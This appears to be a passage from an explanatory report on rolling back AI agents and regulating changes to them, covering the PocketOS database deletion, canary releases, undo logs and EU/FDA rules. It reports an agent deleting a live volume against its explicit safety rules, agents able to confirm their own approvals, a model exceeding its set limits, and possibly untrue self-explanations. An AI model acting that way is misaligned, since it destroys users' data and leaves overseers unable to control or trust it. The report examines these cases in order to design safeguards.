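Both cases suggest asking the company that stores the data what it can recover, rather than relying on the agent's answer. An agent's explanation of what it did also needs checking. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent wrote that it had guessed the command would affect only the test environment, and listed the rules it had broken. Crane treats this as a confession, and it may be accurate, but a language model can write a plausible explanation whether or not it is true, so the hosting company's logs are better evidence.

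Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, and Crane says Railway's tokens can't be limited to particular operations or environments. Abdelwahab says narrower project tokens existed, but acknowledges that the steps for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious. As he describes them, project tokens limit where a token works, not what it can do there, so one for the live project might still have been able to delete the volume.

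Neither account gives a newly released version of the agent as the cause, so there was no release to roll back. The agent at PocketOS wasn't serving customers.

### A refund and an email

Suppose that the online shop's support agent receives a new prompt and begins to refund anyone whose parcel is a day late. Between two and three o'clock, it pays 40 refunds of $50, marks the 40 orders as refunded and emails the customers to tell them. The team notices at three o'clock and has three things to restore:

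| What the team restores | How | What is still wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier agent release | Switch back to the known-good version | The records, the payments and the emails |
| The shop's data | Correct the 40 orders or restore a backup | The payments and the emails |
| The situation outside the shop | Ask for the money back and send corrections | Some customers refuse, and others have already acted on the first email |

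When OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update, its main remedy was to restore an earlier version of the model. An agent with a payment tool needs further steps, because restoring an earlier version does not reverse payments the agent has already made.

A snapshot is a copy of data as it was at one moment. Restoring a two o'clock snapshot of the shop's database would remove the 40 wrong entries, but it would also remove every order placed in the following hour. Worse, the database would have no record of the 40 refunds already paid, so the restored agent might issue some of them again. Similarly, when PocketOS restored its old backup, its newest customers were missing from the database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

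Snapshots also expire. Railway's *Backups* describes a schedule that keeps daily copies for 6 days, weekly copies for 27 and monthly copies for 89. If the shop finds a mistake after ten days, all the daily copies include it, and restoring the most recent clean weekly copy could discard 17 days of work. After 90 days, no clean copy would remain.

A transaction groups several database changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. The shop can put the changed order status and the accounting entry in one transaction, so that a failure halfway through doesn't leave the order marked as refunded without an accounting entry. But the bank and the email service are outside the shop's database, so cancelling the transaction won't recall money or messages already sent.

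It therefore helps if the shop first records the refund as pending, then pays it, and sends the email only after the payment succeeds. If the shop also holds each email for ten minutes, the team has a chance to cancel the most recent ones.

An undo file is often more useful than a snapshot for correcting records. In IT Brew, Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC recommends leaving critical steps to a script that does the same thing every time. The script can keep an audit trail and save either the original state or the exact operation that would restore it. With this file, the shop could correct the 40 orders without changing the new ones. The shop should mark them "refunded in error" rather than "unpaid", because "unpaid" would invite another refund.

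The payments need compensating actions. If 60% of the customers return the money, the shop recovers $1,200 of its $2,000. Charging the others' cards without their agreement might recover more, but it would be a second unwanted action and probably a more serious one. The shop can send a correction for the emails, but a customer who has already bought a replacement elsewhere may still want to keep the refund.

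A person, rather than the agent, should choose these actions, at least until the cause of the failure is known. Abdelwahab warns that an agent that makes a mistake tends to keep going and can make things worse while trying to fix it. For example, if an agent has just paid 40 wrong refunds, a person should decide which ones to reverse.

### Approval, delay and limits

Preventing an irreversible action is usually easier than compensating for it. The obvious method is to require a person's approval, but this offers little protection if the agent can answer the confirmation request itself. Crane therefore wants confirmation that an agent can't complete, for example by text message or email. He also reports that the agent deleted the volume even though PocketOS had given it explicit safety rules. A permission check outside the model can prevent dangerous actions that a rule in a prompt can only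 make less likely.

Requiring approval for every action would recreate the "Always Allow" problem, so the team should reserve it for actions that are hard to undo. IT Brew describes a scheduling agent that shows the user the proposed meeting and asks them to confirm it. It also describes an agent that puts new records in a temporary store, where an employee can undo an overwrite before it affects anyone's pay. These checks take little effort because a person can quickly see whether a meeting or a record is wrong.

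Delaying an irreversible action can make it reversible. Railway's dashboard already let customers undo a deletion within 48 hours, but the API did not. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), published a week after the PocketOS deletion, announced that the API now has the same 48-hour period. Abdelwahab describes the approach as making destructive actions slow and recoverable ones fast.

A delay works only if somebody notices the deletion in time. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, so 48 hours would have been ample. But if an agent deletes a rarely used archive on a Friday afternoon, a 48-hour delay ends on Sunday afternoon, before the office opens. The delay should be longer than the longest time the data might go unwatched, and the system should notify a person when the delay begins.

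Backups need similar protection. Storing them separately helps only if the agent's token can't delete them there too. Railway now waits before deleting backups as well, which is useful, but a cautious customer would also keep a copy with another company.

Payments are harder to delay indefinitely, so limits suit them better. If the shop's refund tool stops after $500 in an hour and needs a person's permission to continue, the faulty agent pays 10 refunds instead of 40. The limit works even if nobody has recognised the fault, and the team knows in advance the most the agent can lose in an hour.

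Rubrik, a data backup and recovery company, released a "rewind" feature in August 2025 that uses snapshots to reverse an agent's changes to files, databases, settings and code. Its head of AI told IT Brew that bank transfers and other actions outside a company's control are harder to undo. A rough test is whether reversing an action requires someone else's cooperation. If it does, the agent should need approval for the action or have a strict limit on it.

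### Why the error budget doesn't help

The error-budget calculation for a web service assumes that harm grows with traffic. This is reasonable when each failure affects one request, but not when one action can delete data that every customer depends on.

The imaginary service in Thurgood's example has an error budget of 1,000 failed requests out of a million over four weeks. If an agent in a 1% canary deletes the shared database, the deletion itself counts as at most one failed request, or 0.1% of the budget. After that, every request that needs the database fails, including those in the control group. At about 1,490 requests an hour, the rest of the budget is gone in 40 minutes. In the earlier example of a buggy web service, the budget lasted 67 hours with a 5% canary.

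Watching the canary closely wouldn't help much. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. In that time, this service would receive about four requests and a 1% canary would probably receive none, so the engineers would have nothing to compare before the data was gone.

A smaller canary does make the disaster less likely to happen during the test. If the new version deletes the database in one request out of 100,000, a canary with 1% of the month's requests has this chance of causing it:

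1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 9.5%

Over all the month's requests, the chance of deleting the database is over 99.99%. The company has a 9.5% chance of losing its whole database during the canary, and a 90.5% chance of seeing no problem and releasing a version that will almost certainly delete the database within a month.

Google's chapter on canarying acknowledges part of this problem by leaving incidents such as data leaks out of its calculation. Deletion is another exception. In an extreme example, PocketOS's agent destroyed the live data while working in a test environment with no customer traffic.

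An average score can also hide the disaster. If the team scores 10,000 canary conversations from 0 to 1, scoring the one in which the agent deleted the database as 0 instead of 1 lowers the average by only 0.0001. A slight improvement in politeness could offset that. Lonkar recommends treating rare catastrophes separately, for instance with hard limits or measures of the worst outcomes, so that good average performance can't compensate for them.

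For an agent that modifies records or triggers actions in other systems, Lonkar suggests a shadow run or a canary in which a person approves the actions, instead of letting the agent act freely on a small share of traffic. The team could also give the canary its own copy of the data, or withhold permission to delete anything. With these restrictions, a 1% canary can limit the damage from an agent's mistakes roughly as it does for a website.

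### Tasks that are still running

A web request usually finishes before a new version can affect it, but an agent may wait days for a person's approval. If the version changes in the meantime, the agent can misread its own earlier work. *Updating AI Agents safely in production* (van Dongen and Guardiani, 2026) gives the example of a fraud-detection agent with a tool that scores transactions from 0 to 10. The tool gives a suspicious transaction an 8, but before the agent reads the result, an update changes the scale to 0–100. The agent then reads 8 as a very low score and lets the transaction through, without any error message.

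A rollback can cause the opposite mistake. For example, a harmless transaction might score 8 out of 100 under the new version. If the team then restores the old version, the agent treats that 8 as highly suspicious. A version that is known to work may therefore fail after it is restored if it uses notes and tool results left by its replacement.

Changing a rule can change how an agent interprets an earlier approval. A manager might approve a refund while the policy requires proof that the carrier lost the parcel. If the new version drops that requirement, the agent could treat the approval as covering refunds the manager never considered. Removing a tool is also risky, because the agent's history will refer to calls it can no longer make or interpret.

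van Dongen and Guardiani propose two rules. A release never changes once it is running, and each task finishes on the release that started it, while new tasks go to the latest one. They work for Restate, which sells software that does this, but their reasoning is sound and Anthropic's practice of running old and new versions side by side is similar. Restate's software also stops with an error when a task's recorded steps conflict with the version trying to continue it. That is much better than continuing with a misread score.

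Keeping tasks on their original release is a problem when that release is faulty. If a service starts 1,000 tasks a day, each takes two days, and the canary gets 5%, about 100 tasks will be running on the new version at any time after the first two days. Sending new customers to the old version leaves those 100 tasks running. The team must find them and decide whether to let them finish, move them to another version or cancel them.

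When a release is rolled back, a running task that only has a summary left to write can probably finish, but one that is about to pay somebody should stop until a person has checked it. Restarting a task from the beginning is safe only if it hasn't acted yet or if the outside services it uses recognise repeated requests. For example, a shop can attach a unique reference to each refund so that its payment company rejects a second request with the same reference.

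Old versions also need security patches, and keeping several of them running on reserved servers costs money. Van Dongen and Guardiani accept that operators will sometimes have to move or restart tasks that may wait for months.

### When the rollback itself fails

Lonkar describes a release process with four states:

1. **Candidate:** the team freezes the proposed change so that nobody can alter it during testing.
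2. **Audit-passed:** the change has passed its statistical tests and the mandatory checks, such as limits on tools and data.
3. **Canary:** the change runs with limited traffic, permissions or workload.
4. **Committed:** it has met canary criteria set in advance and becomes the permanent version.

If the change fails as a canary, the operator restores the old version and takes compensating actions where they apply. Lonkar wants the team to prepare for this by saving the old prompt and anything else the rollback needs, which may include the old tool versions, the traffic-routing settings, and a way to convert the agent's memory back to a form the old version can read.

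The four states describe the release but not its effects, so in the refund example the agent could be safely back on its old version while 40 customers still had the shop's money. A fifth state would help by marking releases that have been withdrawn but whose effects remain. The team would close the case only after it had dealt with every refund.

*Governed Capability Evolution* is one of the few studies to measure how often rollback works. To test rollback, the researchers activated new versions of a simulated robot arm's skills and then disturbed the system with noisy sensors, slow motors or unfamiliar object positions. Rollback restored a safe, working state in 79.6% of 240 attempts, with little variation between kinds of disturbance (78.3% to 81.7%). At that success rate, a team that rolled back once a month would have about a 93% chance of at least one failed rollback in a year.

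The paper also estimates the success rate with parts of the release process removed:

| Release process | Successful rollbacks |
|---|---|
| Complete | 79.6% |
| Without shadow runs | 74.1% |
| Without isolated tests | 66.7% |
| Without checking beforehand that recovery will still work | 58.3% |
| Without monitoring after release | 52.1% |

Only the first figure comes directly from the rollback experiment. The researchers calculated the others from the experiment's records, so those figures may leave out some of the ways removing one part affects the rest.

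The fourth row is the most useful because it suggests that a new version can make itself harder to roll back. In one of the paper's examples, an updated gripping skill succeeds more often but skips a check of the object's alignment, and the rollback procedure depends on that check. In a canary release judged on successful grips, the update would look like an improvement. The shop could have the same problem if a faster refund tool stopped saving the payment references that staff need to correct mistakes.

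With automatic rollback disabled, the process still caught 75% of the faulty versions, but its estimated success rate at restoring a safe state fell to 4.2%.

These percentages don't apply directly to software agents. They may be too high even for real robots, because the simulator can restore an earlier state instantly, while a real arm may be holding something when the rollback begins.

AWS's *AGENTOPS03-BP02 Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment (AgentOps)* recommends that rollback happen automatically when quality falls below a set threshold, and that teams trigger one deliberately when testing the release process.

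Teams should extend those rehearsals to restoring data and reversing effects outside the system. They could delete a test database with the agent's own token, restore it from the backups, and reverse a test refund. PocketOS would probably have learned from such a rehearsal that its live data and backups would disappear together. It would also have learned how long recovery took, which Crane was still trying to find out more than a day after the deletion.

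### Withdrawing an agent and bringing it back

Withdrawals seem to be common in customer service. ITPro's *AI agents aren't cutting it in customer service* reports on a survey of more than 2,500 industry leaders in which 74% said they had shut down or rolled back a customer-facing agent because of governance failures. Sinch, which sells customer communications technology, commissioned the survey. The leading reasons were exposure of customer data (31%), false statements or risks to the brand (22%) and a lack of auditability (16%).

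The figure was higher, at 81%, among organisations that reported fully mature guardrails. Sinch attributes this to better monitoring, which finds failures sooner. That is plausible, and it would make a rollback a sign of competence. But organisations may also have built their guardrails after an embarrassing failure had already led to a rollback.

The better-prepared organisations may be more likely to withdraw at least one agent because they run more agents, even if their monitoring is no better. If each agent has an independent 20% chance of withdrawal, a company with six agents has a 74% chance of withdrawing at least one, and a company with eight has an 83% chance.

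The survey also counts permanent shutdowns together with rollbacks that may have lasted an hour, and relies on organisations to rate their own guardrails. Sinch has an interest in the result, since its chief product officer argues that communications infrastructure should provide many of the safety systems that companies now build themselves. The 74% is reasonable evidence that operators need a way to withdraw agents, but it doesn't show how often agents fail or whether anyone repaired the effects.

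OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company withdrew and then restored access to a model designed for long tasks. OpenAI first gave the model to a limited group inside the company and monitored its use. The model exceeded the limits OpenAI had set, in ways the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, and improved the model and its safeguards. It then replayed a small set of the situations that had gone wrong, with the new safeguards in place, before restoring limited access under continued monitoring.

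It was sensible to return to limited access before any wider release, because the repaired system was effectively a new version. The tests built from incidents are also valuable because they cover failures the company hadn't thought of. But they can't cover the next unexpected failure, so the monitoring had to continue.

The results of the replay are harder to interpret. OpenAI says the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and that those they missed were of low severity, but it gives no rates. It also acknowledges that the model may act differently in each replay, partly by chance and partly because the reconstruction is imperfect. If a model repeats an unwanted action in only 40% of replays without the new safeguards, a single clean replay with them is weak evidence that they work, and even five clean replays in a row would occur by chance 8% of the time. Replaying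 each incident many times, with and without the new safeguards, would show their effect more clearly.

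## What regulators require when an AI system is changed

OpenAI decided for itself what tests its repaired model had to pass before employees could use it again. Companies that make AI for hospitals or hiring have less freedom, because changing their product can create a legal duty to assess it again.

The EU's AI Act is binding law. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Singapore government and a group of six cybersecurity agencies have published advice, although the FDA's advice explains a procedure that US law provides for.

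To compare what regulators require, suppose a hospital has an assistant that books appointments. If a patient's check-up is postponed by two weeks, their tablets may run out first, so the hospital gives the assistant a tool that can change prescriptions. Two more weeks of tablets will usually be harmless, but some drugs require a blood test before more are prescribed, and the same tool could change a dose.

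### What counts as a substantial modification in the EU

The AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are intended for a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, education or law enforcement. Others are products, or safety components of products, that need a third-party check under other EU safety laws, as many medical devices do. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets requirements on matters such as risk management, human oversight and accuracy.

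Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, explains how the Act deals with later changes. Under Article 3(23), a change is a "substantial modification" if the initial conformity assessment did not foresee or plan it and it does at least one of two things:

- It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements.
- It alters the intended purpose for which the system was assessed.

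Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a think tank. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the series, and all three have an interest in how strictly regulators interpret the rules.

Article 43(4) requires "a new conformity assessment procedure in the event of a substantial modification" (European Commission, *Article 43*). This applies even if the current user keeps using the system and nobody resells it.

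Article 43(4) also has an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to these systems are not substantial modifications if the provider specified them in advance, assessed them and recorded them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* describes this learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". That description fits a model that adjusts itself to new data, but not an engineer connecting a prescription tool.

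The provider of a high-risk system could still plan for a new tool in the initial assessment, because the definition of "substantial modification" in Article 3(23) excludes changes foreseen there. Schnurr points out that providers can therefore choose a broad initial assessment, which takes more work at the start but means fewer new assessments later.

Recital 128 is also slightly broader than the definition in Article 3(23), because it covers changes that "may affect" compliance as well as those that do. This matters because a team often can't tell whether a new tool affects accuracy or oversight until it has tested the tool. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties, so a provider could argue for the narrower wording, though following the broader wording would be more cautious.

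Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that uses a high-risk system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer starts using it to choose employees for promotion, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates, the change is probably substantial. Some smaller changes are harder to classify:

- The retailer uses the system for all its vacancies instead of only entry-level ones.
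- It retrains the model on the latest 12 months of applications, which slightly changes the results for some demographic groups.
- It lowers the score that candidates need for the shortlist.
- The vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer version.

The third change alters only a setting and involves no new code or training data. Anthropic also changed only a setting when it lowered Claude Code's reasoning effort, and users complained for a month.

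The *Blue Guide*, the Commission's non-binding guide to EU product rules, offers a rule of thumb that Schnurr considers useful for AI. A change is substantial if it calls for new safeguards because the product has become riskier, poses a new kind of danger or no longer fits the original risk assessment. Under the guide, a manufacturer need not repeat tests of anything the change did not affect. This reduces the work of a new assessment, but a new tool can alter an agent's behaviour on old tasks, so it is hard to be sure which parts are unaffected.

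The Commission plans more specific guidelines on substantial modification, according to a list reproduced in the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. In June 2026 Schnurr described these guidelines as forthcoming. He wants them to include examples of changes that do and do not qualify as substantial modifications. He counts added tools and revised prompts that unlock new abilities among the changes that can alter a system's risk.

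The Commission has published guidance on the same term in a different law, the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, dated 27 July 2026, describes the guidance as non-binding, with 67 practical examples. According to Schnurr, the two laws define the term in similar ways, and a draft of the guidance called for checking whether an update enables new attacks or makes known risks more likely or more serious. These checks are useful for a new tool, but they are about attackers, so an assistant that chooses the wrong dose when no attacker is involved could still pass a security review.

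### How a customer can become the provider

A company that buys an AI system and changes it can take on the legal duties of the company that made it. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, the buyer becomes the provider if it makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, or if it gives a system that was not high-risk a new purpose that makes it high-risk. It then has to carry out the conformity assessment.

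The second situation doesn't require any technical change to the original system. In one of Schnurr's examples, a company uses a general-purpose chatbot to build a tool that ranks job applicants, and so becomes the provider of a high-risk recruitment system. It is less clear whether a company also becomes a provider if it gives all its employees a general assistant and some of them use it to compare CVs. If so, many employers would become providers of high-risk systems without having decided to.

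Agents make this harder because they can choose their own steps. Schnurr thinks Article 25 is poorly suited to an agent that was not deployed for high-risk work but starts doing it as part of a broader task. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems cover connected and agentic systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. If the final version keeps this, a hospital could not easily avoid the rules by splitting a high-risk job among several agents.

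The new provider will probably need help from the original provider, which knows how the system works. Article 25 requires the original provider to supply information, technical access and other assistance, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Schnurr adds that the Act does not appear to require the new provider to tell the original provider about the modification. The original provider could therefore keep releasing updates without knowing that its booking assistant now changes prescriptions.

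### The postponed dates

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates for high-risk systems, which replace the general start date of 2 August 2026:

| Kind of high-risk system | New start date |
|---|---|
| Systems for the purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
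| Systems in products covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already in use before the relevant date get gentler treatment. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that they come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. (Systems intended for public authorities have a separate rule, which may matter to public hospitals.)

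This could encourage companies to rush new tools into their products before the deadline and then change as little as possible. A tool connected in July 2028 might not need the conformity assessment that it would need if connected in September. After the deadline, companies might also put off changes that would make their systems safer. Other laws still apply in the meantime, so the hospital would still have to comply with EU medical-device law.

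### Is a canary release allowed before the assessment?

If a change is a substantial modification of a high-risk system, the provider may have to finish a new conformity assessment before any user sees the change. A canary release could then come too late to provide evidence for the assessment.

Schnurr considers the law unclear on how to treat a company that gives some of its users an updated version of an existing service. A regulator could regard this as research on the new version or as deployment of a modified system. The AI Act exempts research and testing done before a system goes on the market, but not "testing in real-world conditions".

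Under Article 60 of the EU AI Act, a company can test high-risk systems on real users if it has a testing plan, registers the test, is overseen by the authorities and gets participants' informed consent. To keep a fair control group, the company should ask for consent first and then randomly split only those who consent between the old and new versions.

A shadow run may be easier to justify, because nobody's treatment depends on the new version's answers. But it still uses real patients' requests, and the law defines real-world testing to include temporary tests outside a laboratory or simulation. A hospital would be wise to ask its regulator whether a shadow run is exempt. The hospital would also have to disconnect the prescription tool during the run.

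Rollback should usually raise fewer legal problems, because it returns the system to a version that has already been assessed. This is another reason to keep an exact record of that version, including its tools and prompts.

### The FDA's plan for future changes

A manufacturer in the US generally has to make a marketing submission to the FDA before selling a medical device, and some later changes require another. For AI, which manufacturers may want to update often, the FDA accepts a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The manufacturer describes future changes in its submission and, if the FDA authorises the plan, can make them without a new submission each time.

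The FDA issued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, on 18 August 2025, according to National Law Review. The FDA Group's *Guidance Breakdown* identifies its legal basis as section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The guidance is not binding, so a manufacturer may propose another approach that satisfies the law.

A plan has three parts, which the previous version, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), names and defines. Suppose a company sells software that warns nurses when a patient's condition is getting worse. Its plan might look like this:

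| Part of the plan | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of Modifications | The specific changes the company intends to make | Retrain the model once a year to reduce false alarms |
| Modification Protocol | How the company will develop, test and release them | Test on 2,000 new patients, and release only if the software detects at least 95% of those who deteriorate |
| Impact Assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the company will reduce the risks | Nurses get fewer false alarms but may miss some patients, so the company monitors missed cases and can restore the old version |

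If only 100 of the 2,000 patients deteriorate, a measured detection rate of 95% could easily be 4 points too high or too low. The plan should therefore set a minimum number of deteriorating patients. It should also set limits for groups such as the elderly.

The 2024 version divides the protocol into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. The update procedures would be a natural place to describe a staged rollout, including who can stop it and what result should trigger a rollback. The FDA would then review the release process along with the product.

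Ballard Spahr's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices* explains that a plan frees the manufacturer from new applications only for the changes it covers. Under the 2024 version, discussed in Baumhardt's *Small Change* (2025), a plan should contain a limited number of specific modifications. "Retrain on new patients from the same hospitals" is specific enough to test, but "connect useful tools" is not, because nobody can write a test for a tool they haven't chosen.

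The FDA's approach is easier to apply to new features than the exception in Article 43(4), which covers only systems that keep learning. But both require someone to describe the change and its limits before making it.

### The advice on agents from Singapore and six cyber agencies

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) introduced its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026 and updated it on 20 May. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as guidance with four dimensions, the first being to assess and bound the risks. The update added case studies and new advice on topics such as groups of agents, agents from outside companies, and automation bias (people's tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily).

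The advice to "bound" a risk is particularly useful when an agent gains a tool. The hospital could limit its new tool to two-week extensions of a few low-risk drugs, which would prevent dose changes whatever the assistant decided. Automation bias also matters, because a pharmacist who has approved 200 correct extensions may barely look at the next one.

On 1 May 2026, two US agencies and one each from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on agentic AI (NCSC-NZ, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, 2026). It covers risks from an agent's behaviour, components, connections to other systems and later use. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) calls it the first cybersecurity guidance from these five countries specifically on agentic AI.

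The agencies recommend building in security from the outset and deploying agents progressively, starting with lower-risk tasks, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*. Nubank and Airbnb staged their rollouts by giving new versions to more and more customers, whereas the agencies advise operators to stage theirs by the risk of the agent's tasks.

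The hospital could combine the two methods. The assistant could first read prescriptions and flag those that will run out, then draft extensions for a pharmacist, and only then extend some prescriptions itself. The hospital would start each stage with a small group of patients. A canary that gave the assistant full power to prescribe for 1% of patients would limit how many patients are affected but not what the assistant can do.

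Both documents are guidance, so neither creates a legal duty to re-assess an agent when it gains a tool. A contract or insurer could still require a hospital to follow them, and doing so would help the hospital show that it had been careful.

### What the hospital would have to do

Before the change, the booking assistant is probably not high-risk in the EU. Under the Digital Omnibus, a safety component's purpose must be to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. The Omnibus excludes systems intended solely for purposes such as convenience, automation or service efficiency, even if they are part of a regulated product.

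The prescription tool may change this. If the hospital intends the assistant to decide on treatment, for example by choosing a dose, the assistant could become a medical device that needs a third-party check, and therefore a high-risk AI system. Since it was not high-risk before, it has no earlier conformity assessment to compare the change with. The part of Article 25 about new purposes would apply, and the hospital would become the provider if it made the change itself. If the vendor made the change, the vendor would keep the provider's duties.

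The answer may be different if a doctor makes each decision and the assistant only enters it in the records. The assistant would then be closer to an office tool, though it could still enter the wrong drug. The hospital should write down which of these uses it intends and set the tool's permissions to match. If the documents say the tool only enters doctors' decisions but it can change any prescription, the written purpose will be a poor guide to the risk.

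In the US, the FDA's definition of a device includes products intended for use in treating disease. Booking appointments doesn't seem to fit that definition, but choosing a dose probably does. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) can't help if the assistant has never been through a marketing submission, because the FDA reviews the plan as part of that submission. If the assistant were already an authorised device, its plan would have to cover the addition of dose selection, and a plan for adding clinics to the calendar would not cover that.

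| Text | What the new tool means for the hospital | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | If the tool makes the assistant high-risk, a conformity assessment by whoever made the change, under rules that start in August 2028 for medical devices | Yes |
| FDA rules | If the tool makes the assistant a medical device, probably a marketing submission, which could include a plan for later changes | The law is, but the guidance on plans is not |
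| Singapore's framework | Assess the new risk and limit what the tool can do | No |
| Six agencies' guidance | Start with lower-risk tasks before letting the assistant prescribe | No |

The hospital's strongest reason for a new assessment is that an error could now give a patient the wrong drug, rather than just cause a missed appointment, as with the old assistant. This risk begins the day the hospital connects the tool, even if no law yet requires the hospital to act.

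### Should regulators assess each change or approve some in advance?

One approach is to do a new assessment for every addition. The other is to approve classes of change in advance, along with the tests each change must pass. There are good arguments for both on cost, speed and safety.

The cost depends mainly on how often the system changes. Suppose a full assessment costs $40,000, while an advance plan costs $150,000 to prepare and another $5,000 for each change. With four changes, separate assessments cost $160,000 and the plan costs $170,000. From the fifth change onwards the plan is cheaper, and with 12 changes it costs $210,000 instead of $480,000. A small company that updates its product once a year might reasonably prefer separate assessments.

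Advance approval is also faster. If each full assessment takes six weeks and a company does them one at a time, 12 monthly changes would take 72 weeks to assess, and the company would fall further behind each month. Schnurr argues that the EU should not interpret "substantial modification" so broadly that companies avoid improving their systems for fear of a new assessment.

Speed can itself be a safety benefit. Suppose an update would prevent two wrong prescriptions a week, and a full assessment takes five weeks longer than the tests in an advance plan. The wait allows ten wrong prescriptions. Now suppose that the update might contain a fault that the plan's tests would miss, that such a fault would cause 400 wrong prescriptions, and that a full assessment has a 50% chance of catching it. The value of the full assessment depends on how likely the fault is:

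| Chance of a fault that the plan's tests miss | Wrong prescriptions the full assessment prevents, on average | Wrong prescriptions the delay allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 10 |
| 5% | 10 | 10 |
| 30% | 60 | 10 |

A full assessment does more harm than good in the first row of the table and is clearly worthwhile in the last. Routine retraining may belong near the top and a new power to prescribe near the bottom, although nobody has measured these rates. The comparison also assumes that all wrong prescriptions are equally bad. If the fault could kill a patient, a full assessment would be worth the wait even if the fault were much less likely.

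The best argument for assessing every change is that a plan can cover only what the people who wrote it thought of. Schnurr describes a hospital with four connected AI systems. One estimates the risk of surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm after the operation. If the first system's provider recalibrates it under an approved plan, the alarm system may become less reliable even though nobody has changed it. For example, if the update moves 80 of 1,000 patients from high to low risk, those 80 will have a less sensitive alarm, which its makers never tested with the new scores.

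A fresh assessment of the first system alone might also miss this. The plan can address this by including a test of the whole chain, or at least by requiring the provider to warn the makers of the systems that depend on its scores.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose a plan allows each update to lower the share of deteriorating patients the system detects by up to 1 percentage point. After ten updates, that share could be 10 points lower than in the version the regulator approved, even though every update stayed within the limit. Schnurr suggests that the EU could periodically check whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification, while acknowledging that this would add to companies' work. A precaution that takes less work is to compare each update with the originally assessed version as well as the previous one.

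Besides speed, advance approval has a safety benefit. The company must set the pass mark before it sees the results, which makes a bad result harder to explain away when a launch is close. But the company also has an incentive to request approval for classes of change so broad that almost any change fits, and a regulator that accepts them gives up most of its control.

On balance, it makes sense to approve classes of change in advance if they don't alter the agent's access or powers, and to do a new risk assessment when a change adds powers. This rule is simple enough for an engineer to apply before connecting a new tool or agent, but it can miss harmful changes. OpenAI's sycophantic update gave GPT-4o no new tools, so even the approved classes need tests that measure more than user satisfaction.

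The hospital could then get advance approval to add clinics to the assistant's calendar and reword its reminders, if each change passed a fixed set of booking tests. The prescription tool would need its own assessment, and might start with two-week extensions that a pharmacist approves. Removing the pharmacist's approval later would require another assessment, even though the model, prompt and tool would be the same.
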